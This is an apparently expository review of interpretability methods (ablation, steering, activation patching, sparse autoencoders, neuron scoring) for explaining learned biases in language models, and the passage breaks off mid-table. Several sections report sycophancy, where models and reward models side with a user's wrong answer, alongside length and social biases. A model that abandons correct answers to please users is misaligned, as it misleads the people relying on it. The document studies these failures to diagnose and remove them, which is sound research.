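# Localised features, distributed geometry and small circuits as explanations of learned biases in language models

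## Learned biases and three ways to explain them inside a model

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text and then train further, often on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The further training strengthens whatever raises the training score, including some behaviour the developers did not want. A *learned bias* is a systematic tendency, acquired in training, for a model's outputs to depend on something they should not, or to lean in a way nobody intended. The term covers prejudice against a social group, but also more mundane tendencies, such as giving higher marks to longer answers. It is unrelated to the "bias terms" in neural-network textbooks, which are constants that a layer adds to its output.

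Researchers have tried to explain such biases with one of three structures inside a neural network: a few neurons or features, a geometric pattern across thousands of numbers, or a small circuit of connected parts. These explanations sometimes conflict, but they often address different questions about the same model.

### Three biases

The definition becomes testable once someone fixes what the output ought to ignore. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, do this for judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Let $s(x)$ be the score, from 1 to 10, that a judge gives to an input $x$ (a question with an answer), and let $T$ be an edit that alters the surface of the answer while keeping its facts and logic. An unbiased judge satisfies

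$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many inputs. A significant gap between the two sides is a scoring bias. The average matters because a single score can move for no particular reason. The choice of $T$ matters more, since people have to decide which edits are irrelevant, and they can disagree.

A reward model is a network that gives an answer a single score, which developers use as a stand-in for human preference when they train a language model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models often score long responses highly whether or not they are helpful. But longer answers are sometimes more helpful, so a correlation between length and reward is weak evidence of bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore hold correctness fixed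 while varying length. For each grade-school maths problem in a set, they prepared a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a padded correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

None of the five reward models passed the test, and they failed in opposite directions. An older model, built on the DeBERTa network, usually preferred the padded correct answer to the incorrect one, but did no better than chance when the two were of similar length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, gave padded answers lower scores, so a short incorrect answer could outscore a long correct one. "Length bias" can therefore mean a bias towards either longer or shorter answers.

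The second example is reported popularity. Xu and colleagues appended a note to an otherwise identical answer, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge, notes reporting disapproval lowered the mean score by 1.56 points from a baseline of 5.84, averaged over nine benchmarks. Notes reporting approval also lowered the score slightly on all nine benchmarks, by 0.18 to 0.78 points. An explanation of this bias has to account for the asymmetry. A single internal quantity for popularity that pushed scores up when high and down when low would not produce it.

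The last example is sycophancy, or agreement with a mistaken user. It occurs in both reward models and chat models, and Fein and colleagues think flawed reward models may cause it in chat models. They took questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models they tested favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) study sycophancy in chat models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They collect multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong once the user writes something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

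### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. The list at a given layer is called an *activation*. Each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers, and the running total is called the *residual stream*.

Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. Its *attention heads* move information between tokens: a head computes how much weight each earlier token should get and copies information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. Its feed-forward block, or MLP, handles each token separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, puts each hidden value through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result back down to the original size. A *neuron*, in what follows, is one of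 those hidden values. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the final activation is therefore the sum of the token's initial representation and everything each component has added. A chat model turns this sum into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. A reward model turns it into one number, $r = w \cdot h_{\text{final}} + b$, where $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant.

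Models with eight billion parameters often have activations of 4,096 numbers, and each such activation is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A *direction* is a unit vector in that space along which some property varies, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation lies along it. A *feature* is a property of the input or upcoming output that the model represents, such as whether the user has stated an opinion. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction with a strength. A single neuron is the special case of a direction with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else.

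That special case is more worth taking seriously in some parts of a model than in others. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each hidden value separately, so the individual positions matter to the computation. No such function acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have a model that computes exactly the same outputs. Barez and colleagues describe the MLP's hidden layer as having a privileged basis and the residual stream as lacking one.

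*Superposition* means storing more features than a space has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, because a space cannot have more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a well-supported hypothesis, not an established fact.

### Three claims that could be false

With these terms each explanation can take the form of a claim that an experiment might refute.

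In the localised explanation, a few units of a named kind, such as three neurons or one feature, carry the bias. This explanation fails if removing those units leaves the bias mostly intact. It also fails if removing the same number of randomly chosen units affects the bias just as much, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend that comparison as a routine control.

In the distributed explanation, a pattern across many units carries the bias, and no single unit contributes much. The pattern may be one direction or a *subspace*, meaning all the combinations of several directions. The explanation is wrong if moving an activation along the pattern changes the bias no more than moving it equally far in a random direction. It is also wrong if a handful of the units in the pattern produce the whole effect, because the bias is then localised.

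In a circuit explanation, a small set of connected components computes the bias. This is more specific than the other two explanations because it identifies where information about the length or the user's opinion enters, which components pass it to which others, and where it changes the output. If the explanation is correct, cutting the identified connections should remove the bias, while disrupting the rest of the model should leave it in place.

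Localised and distributed explanations describe what the model represents, while a circuit describes how it computes, so either can be true alongside a circuit. For example, four attention heads might detect the user's opinion and each add a vector to the residual stream. The circuit is tiny, but the vectors may have thousands of non-zero entries. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that find an informative direction, to detect when a model would give in to a user's disagreement. The signal was most predictive in a small subset of middle-layer attention heads and more diffuse in the MLPs and the residual stream. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reduced the number of reversals, most reliably at those same heads. The explanation therefore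 involves both a few heads and a direction, and whether the signal counts as concentrated depends on which components one examines.

### A four-neuron example

The dependence is easy to see in a layer of four neurons, which is small enough to calculate by hand. All four neurons are at zero for an ordinary answer. A biasing cue, such as a note about popularity, shifts their values, and the output is a weighted sum of these values, with fixed weights. Here are two ways the cue could change the output by the same amount.

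| | Concentrated layer | Spread layer |
|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by the cue | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Output weights | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Change in output | 2 | 2 |
| Change left after deleting neuron 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Change left after deleting the shift's direction | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the first neuron removes the bias in the concentrated layer but leaves three quarters of it in the spread layer. A researcher who counts neurons will therefore call the first bias localised and the second distributed. Both shifts have length 1 (four times 0.5 squared is 1), and each is a single direction, so a researcher who counts directions will find exactly one in either layer. Both researchers are right, because "localised" has a meaning only relative to a stated kind of unit. A claim that a bias is localised can't be checked unless it names that unit.

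The two columns do not always differ in substance. If we rotate the coordinates of the spread layer so that the first axis runs along (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), its shift becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and its weights become (2, 0, 0, 0). The columns differ only in notation in the residual stream, where no operation singles out the original axes, but they differ in substance in the hidden layer of an MLP.

The choice of unit also affects what else an experiment disrupts. The spread layer can also hold other features, such as one for politeness along (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the popularity direction. Deleting neuron 1 reduces both features by a quarter, while deleting the popularity direction leaves politeness unchanged. The layer has room for four perpendicular directions, each using all four neurons, and a fifth feature would have to overlap with at least one of them. So a neuron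 that responds to several unrelated things is not by itself proof of superposition, as Barez and colleagues also caution about real models.

### Ablation, steering and activation patching

The size of a component's direct contribution to a model's output can be a poor guide to whether it causes a bias. These contributions can be calculated because the final activation is a sum. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, splits the output of a 32-layer reward model exactly into 65 terms plus a constant, with one term for each attention block, one for each MLP and one for the initial representation. Nadaf then replaced components' activations to see which of them changed the reward, using about 695 pairs of better and worse answers. If the components with the largest contributions also had the largest effects, the two rankings would correlate at close to 1.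 The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for one reward model, Skywork, and −0.027 for another, ArmoRM. Later components react to earlier ones, so a component that adds almost nothing to the output directly may still matter a great deal through its effect on later components. A component with a large contribution may matter less than expected because others can do the same job when it is replaced.

Researchers therefore intervene on a part of the model to test whether it is *necessary* for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of the behaviour lost when they remove the part, and sufficiency as the share that remains when they remove everything else. Neuron 1 scores 1 on both measures in the concentrated layer and 0.25 on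 both in the spread layer. The measures agree because the example uses simple addition, and they may not agree in real networks.

**Ablation** removes something and records what changes. The crudest version sets a component's output to zero. Since zero may be a value the component never normally takes, many researchers substitute its average over a dataset. To ablate a direction $p$, Fein and colleagues subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

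$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p .$$

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a bias. A component may serve many purposes, so the bias could vanish merely because the model has stopped working properly. A good ablation study therefore also reports *specificity*, or how far the intervention changes the target behaviour while leaving other behaviour alone. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because some networks contain backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. A weak effect therefore does not rule a component out as a contributor to the bias. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites an estimate that backups compensate for about 70% of the loss, in which case a head can look less than a third as important as it is.

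**Steering** adds a direction to a model's activations instead of removing one: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the bias then appears on an input with no biasing cue, adding $v$ was enough to cause it. Xu and colleagues steered judge models and obtained biased scores for clean answers. Subtracting the direction brought the scores of biased answers back near their baseline, and random directions of the same length had effects at least ten times smaller. They call this "interventional sufficiency" and do not claim that the judge normally produces biased scores this way.

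The four-neuron example shows why this reservation is serious. In the spread layer, adding 2 to neuron 1 alone changes the output by 2, just as the popularity note does, but no popularity note ever changes the layer in that way. Steering can therefore produce the effect through a change that is not part of the normal mechanism. Reverse steering doesn't establish necessity either, because it subtracts a fixed amount regardless of what the activation contained, so it may only offset a bias that arose elsewhere.

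**Activation patching** copies some of the activations from one run of a model into a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting, say, the output of one MLP with the saved version, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every MLP shows in which ones the landmark matters. Patching preserves whatever the MLPs do for English grammar or for sentences about places, because the two prompts have these in common, whereas ablating the same MLPs would disrupt that processing too.

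Copying activations between runs tests something different in each direction. In the *clean* run the model shows the behaviour, and in the *corrupted* run it does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or *noising*, tests whether the part is necessary. The results differ when components depend on each other. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough on its own, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no effect. A study that patches single components in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism.

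Chen and colleagues' work on sycophancy shows the method applied to a bias. Their plain run contains only the question, and their deceptive run adds the user's wrong opinion. They copy activations at the last token from the plain run into the deceptive one and measure recovery by the difference $\Delta$ between the logits of the correct and the sycophantic answer:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{deceptive}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{deceptive}}} .$$

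A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. If $\Delta$ were 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 after patching, recovery would be one half. This experiment is denoising if the behaviour of interest is the correct answer. If it is the sycophantic answer, the same experiment is noising, and it shows which activations the bias depended on. So a report that calls components "necessary" or "sufficient" also has to name the behaviour.

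This kind of patching would also flag components that simply pass on the model's answer, whether or not an opinion influenced it. To separate these from components specific to opinions, the researchers added a run with no opinion in which they swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer changed from, say, D to B for a legitimate reason. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching the residual stream undid the legitimate change only from layer 17 onwards, but began to undo the sycophantic change around layer 12. Some information about the opinion had therefore reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

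Patching individual heads then identified a group in the early layers that mattered for the opinion but hardly at all for the swapped letters. Ablating a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and left accuracy on plain questions nearly unchanged, which is evidence that the heads are both necessary for the sycophancy and specific to it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the same procedure showed the opinion signal spread over more heads. "Localised" therefore describes Llama better than the other two models, even though the bias and the unit of analysis were the same in all three.

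Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that patching results hold only for the kind of prompt that produced them. Chen and colleagues tested whether their own results carried over to other prompts. Eight of the ten most influential early heads in Llama stayed the same when the researchers switched from multiple-choice to free-form questions, but only four did when the user offered no alternative answer and just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads that mattered only under this vaguer pressure encoded the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers conclude that these heads suppress that answer.

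## Explaining a bias by a few extracted features

Superposition and the arbitrary axes of the residual stream make it hard to explain a bias using individual neurons. Researchers can instead use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If this works well, a bias that involves thousands of activation values may turn out to depend on a few dozen directions, and a person can look up what activates each one.

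### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

An SAE handles the activations at one place in a model, such as the output of one MLP. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector giving the direction of one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's strength on the current token. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero on any given token. The vector $b$ is the same for every input. The *reconstruction* $\hat{x}$ is the sum plus $b$, and the *error term* $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the reconstruction misses.

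To get the strengths, the SAE multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. Researchers train the matrix, the constants and the directions together on activations from ordinary text. Marks and colleagues used about two billion tokens for each SAE on Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

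The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second adds a penalty for every unit of a feature's strength, so a feature is worth using only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty is necessary because the dictionary has far more directions than the activation has dimensions (32,768 against 512 in Pythia-70M), so there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum of many features.

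The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are clearly present, even when there is only one feature. Suppose an activation has a component of size $a$ along that feature's direction. The best strength is the non-negative $f$ that minimises $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is $a-\lambda/2$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a component of 0.1 gets a strength of zero, which is the sparsity that researchers want. But a component of 1 gets a strength of 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the feature in the error term.

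Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs, which Marks and colleagues used for the larger model Gemma-2-2B, set strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leave larger ones unchanged. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest strengths for each token.

### Labelling a feature and measuring its effect

Training doesn't label the directions it produces, so a person or a language model labels each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest and the tokens whose logits it raises most. These two kinds of evidence can suggest different roles for the same feature, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly affect the output. For example, a feature could be active on every "she" in a text, and be labelled accurately, but it would not explain a gender bias if it hardly influenced what the model does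 next.

The effect has to come from a separate measurement. Let $m$ be a number computed from the output, such as a classifier's loss on the correct answer. The effect of feature $i$ is the change in $m$ when its strength goes to zero:

$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x).$$

If the loss rises, the feature was helping. Measuring this directly takes one extra run per feature, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers estimate it from the slope of $m$:

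$$\text{IE}_i \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features at once. Removing a feature with strength 3 and slope −0.2 would raise the loss by an estimated 0.6. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the feature's strength, and it can be badly wrong when the relationship is curved. A small change barely affects a classifier that is already certain, so the slope can be close to zero even if removing the whole feature would change the answer. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low in some early parts of the model, so they averaged the slope at ten points between zero and full strength.

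The estimates only produce a shortlist. The test is to ablate a chosen set $S$ of features and run the model on

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,v_i .$$

The error term stays in $x'$ unchanged.

### The biographies experiment

Marks and colleagues developed a method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), that applies these steps to a learned bias. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and a classifier could fit the data equally well by learning either. They trained one linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M and another on those from Gemma-2-2B.

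The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The Pythia classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender.

The researchers then shortlisted the features with the largest estimated effects, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma, and inspected each one. Many of the Pythia features responded to gendered pronouns or names. A few concerned the profession, including one active on words about nursing and one active on passages about science and academia. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the task and ablated them. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the ablated activations, using the same biased training set. They used the balanced biographies only for testing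 and some of the comparisons.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups, and a gender accuracy of 50 is chance level.

| | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 87.4 | 81.9 | 61.9 | 67.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
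| Random features ablated | 87.5 | 82.3 | 61.8 | 67.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 54.0 | 51.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 52.0 | 52.4 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neurons ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 73.2 | 84.3 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features ablated, chosen with balanced labels | 54.3 | 53.7 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 49.4 | 50.6 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

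After SHIFT, the classifiers' predictions matched gender at close to the chance rate in both models. With retraining, the classifiers were about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the choice of features. Concept bottleneck probing, a rival method that gives the classifier only an activation's similarity to each concept in a list, also did well, reaching 83.3% on profession with Pythia and 90.2% with Gemma. The Gemma figure is higher than SHIFT's before retraining but lower than SHIFT's afterwards.

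The comparison with neurons favours features. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose among them by hand, so they used the balanced labels, which SHIFT did not have, to find the 55 neurons (43 in Gemma) that contributed most to gender predictions. Ablating these neurons helped somewhat in Pythia but made the Gemma classifier worse, because they also carried information about profession. However, the researchers use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against the hidden units of an MLP, where, unlike in the residual stream, the axes matter.

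The 55 features are few compared with the roughly 620,000 in all the Pythia dictionaries, so the bias is highly localised by that measure. But they make up most of the 67 features on the shortlist, and no single "gender feature" accounts for the result. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) note in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* that SAEs can split a broad concept into several narrower features or leave gaps in a feature that looks interpretable. Separate features for pronouns, names and other cues are what one would expect if gender had been split in this way.

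The researchers created this artificial bias through their choice of training data for a classifier attached to a language model, and the task had only two professions. The experiment shows which features that classifier relied on, but it provides no direct evidence that a bias from human feedback, such as sycophancy, would separate as neatly into readable features.

### What the error term can hide

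An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly on almost every token. In Pythia-70M, the reconstructions explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, depending on the location in the model. The ablation leaves any gender information in the reconstruction error intact.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the remainder can matter. Marks and colleagues looked for the features that Pythia and Gemma use to match a verb to its subject, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the models. But ablating a few well-chosen features also eliminated the ability, even with every error term left in place. The error terms were therefore necessary but not sufficient for choosing the right verb. The first version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the error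 terms accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better.

For the biographies, the retraining step gives the best indication of whether the error terms carry a gender signal. The classifier was retrained on the ablated activations, error terms included, with labels that gender still predicted perfectly. A strong gender signal in the error terms would have let it relearn the bias, but its answers matched gender only 52.0% of the time in Pythia and 52.4% in Gemma. A weaker signal could have gone unused, because profession predicted the labels just as well. A stricter test would be to train a new classifier to predict gender from the ablated activations.

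Some of Gemma's features are active mainly on the beginning-of-sequence token. Marks and colleagues could not interpret these features and left them in place, even though they can have large effects on the output.

### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant

SHIFT replaces balanced data with a person's judgement. In the biographies experiment, the features that people chose worked as well as those chosen with balanced labels in Pythia, and only slightly worse in Gemma.

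It was also an easy case, since few people would argue that gender should decide whether someone counts as a nurse. Length bias would be harder, because if a reward model has a feature that is active on step-by-step explanations, one annotator might see a preference for padding and another a legitimate preference for thoroughness. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks. SHIFT doesn't settle such disagreements, but it does narrow them to specific features.

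A clear label is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automatic labelling still produced descriptions that predicted well when some of the features would be active. Most of the features did not reappear when the researchers trained another SAE on the same model.

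### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

SAEs trained from different random starting values can learn different dictionaries. If the features in an explanation merely result from one run's starting values, it is hard to say that the model's bias is "in" them.

To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

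Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. This held even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, to make the comparison fair given that unstable features were active less than half as often. Unstable features also tended to have superficial labels. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

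The finding that different SAEs recover different features but the same subspace concerns this unstable minority. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned closely matching subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues used a small simulation to show how this can happen. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, since many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

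If a bias depended on unstable features, naming them individually would describe one SAE more than the model. The subspace they span would be the reproducible finding, so the explanation would become a distributed one. Even that might not be very informative, because the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions. Placing a bias in that subspace would narrow the search only a little.

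SHIFT probably does not have much of this problem, at least in Pythia. Its Pythia SAEs used the penalty on total strength described above, and when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs of that type on GPT-2, fewer than 1% of features were unstable and 76% to 81% were stable. Those SAEs gave less accurate reconstructions than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, which leaves more in the error term. For JumpReLU SAEs, the type SHIFT used on Gemma, 3% to 5% of features were unstable. However, these figures come from a different language model from the ones SHIFT used, and stability varied between models and layers.

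"Reappearing" is also a loose standard. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and deleting one of two directions that far apart leaves about 71% of the other's length. Two SAEs could therefore agree on a feature by this measure and still give different results when it is ablated. Repeating the whole experiment with a second set of SAEs would be more convincing than matching their directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly recommend, more generally, that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and check it against other levels of description.

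### SAE features and simple directions

Another way to get a direction for a concept is to average the activations over texts that contain it and over texts that do not, then subtract one average from the other. This *mean difference* takes much less compute because it needs no dictionary or second network.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The mean difference used 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection score in the table below is the chance that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and reflects whether the steered model expresses the concept, follows instructions and writes fluently.

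| | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The poor detection score in the second row is surprising because the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead closed about nine tenths of the gap with the mean difference, so most of the detection problem lay in the SAEs' labels. Wu and colleagues also say that these automatic labels were often too shallow. Better selection did not improve steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) similarly reports a gap between how interpretable a feature is and how useful it is for steering.

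In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and also required each feature to have some influence on the output. When they tuned the strength separately for each feature, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. Its score was well above the benchmark's mean-difference score, but the concepts were different. The procedure also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas someone studying a bias can't choose the concept that the SAE represents best.

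Both of these studies tested adding a concept, whereas explaining a bias usually requires removing one. Drechsel and Herbold come closer by testing both, across ten language models and 15 tasks, including gender, race and religion. Their intervention score is the average of how much the probability of a target word, such as "she", rises when they strengthen the concept and how much it falls when they weaken it. They allowed only interventions that left the model's general language ability nearly intact. SAE features had the lowest average score of all the methods, 0.050, or a shift of about five percentage points. Choosing features from activations just before the target word raised it to 0.075. The mean difference was the best method for detection, but for intervention, both it and SAE features did worse than directions based on gradients, which measure how the model's loss responds to small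 changes.

These weak results are compatible with SHIFT's, because the benchmarks intervened with one selected feature for each concept, while SHIFT removed dozens of features throughout the model. A single SAE feature can give little control over gender even when 55 features together account for nearly all of a classifier's gender bias.

SHIFT also addressed a case where the mean difference works poorly. Subtracting the average male professor from the average female nurse gives a direction that mixes gender with profession, and deleting it would damage both. The SAEs, trained on general text, had separate features for the two. Anyone who already suspects a gender bias can avoid the mixture by using other examples, such as sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and Drechsel and Herbold built their contrasts in much this way. The case for SAEs is therefore strongest when nobody yet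 knows what a biased model is responding to. Once the concept is known and examples can be collected, a simple direction takes less computation and, in these comparisons, detects the concept at least as well.

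## Explaining a bias by individual neurons

A model's own neurons need no dictionary and no second network, so looking for a bias among them is cheap. The hidden units of an MLP are the natural place to start, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. In many recent models, including Llama, the value of neuron $i$ is the product of two numbers computed from the incoming activation $x$:

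$$a_i(x) = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

The lists $g_i$ and $u_i$ are learned weights. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate on the second. The neuron adds $a_i(x)\,d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is a vector that is the same for every input. Setting the neuron to zero removes only this contribution from the layer's output.

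### Finding candidate neurons

The simplest method looks for neurons that respond differently to two nearly identical prompts. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, wrote 70 pairs of English prompts and 100 pairs of Spanish ones. In one pair, a Christian or a Muslim applies for a job, and the prompt breaks off after "The interviewer thought". For each neuron they averaged the activation over the tokens of each prompt and compared the two averages:

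$$\text{BiasScore}_i = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\bar{a}_i(p_1) - \bar{a}_i(p_2)\right|.$$

Here $P$ is the set of pairs for one category, such as religion, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prompts in a pair. The search takes minutes on a consumer graphics card. The score measures how strongly a neuron responds to the attribute, not how much it biases the output, so a neuron that helped the model recall that Muslims fast during Ramadan could also score highly. The absolute value also discards the sign, so the list mixes neurons that push towards a stereotype with neurons that push against it.

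Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, use a method that does take the output into account. They turn a stereotype into a sentence with a gap, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and record how much more probable the model finds "Women" than "Men". Call this difference $G$. *Integrated gap gradients* estimate each neuron's contribution to it:

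$$\text{IG}^2_i = \frac{a_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial G}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{m}a_i}.$$

As in SHIFT, this multiplies the activation by a slope averaged over several points (here $m$) between zero and the actual activation. The score keeps its sign, so the top-ranked neurons are those that favour the stereotyped answer.

For comparison, Gamboa and colleagues also tried *activation probability entropy*, which does not use the model's output. It selects neurons that are active mainly on sentences expressing one kind of bias. They acknowledge that, because their unbiased sentences came from Wikipedia, the method may partly select neurons that respond to differences in writing style.

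### Switching the neurons off

Both teams tested their candidates on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions the text does not settle the answer, and the correct choice is "unknown". Gamboa and colleagues compute the bias score as

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1\right).$$

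A model that answers "unknown" 40% of the time and picks the stereotyped person in three quarters of the other cases scores $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. A model that always picks one of the two people at random scores zero.

Gamboa and colleagues ran the test in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They measured general ability separately, with knowledge questions in the same languages.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
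|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score, unaltered model | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Bias score, entropy neurons at zero | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Bias score, gradient neurons at zero | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy, unaltered model | 53.5% | 57.1% | 41.0% |
| Accuracy, gradient neurons at zero | 43.2% | 52.7% | 39.5% |

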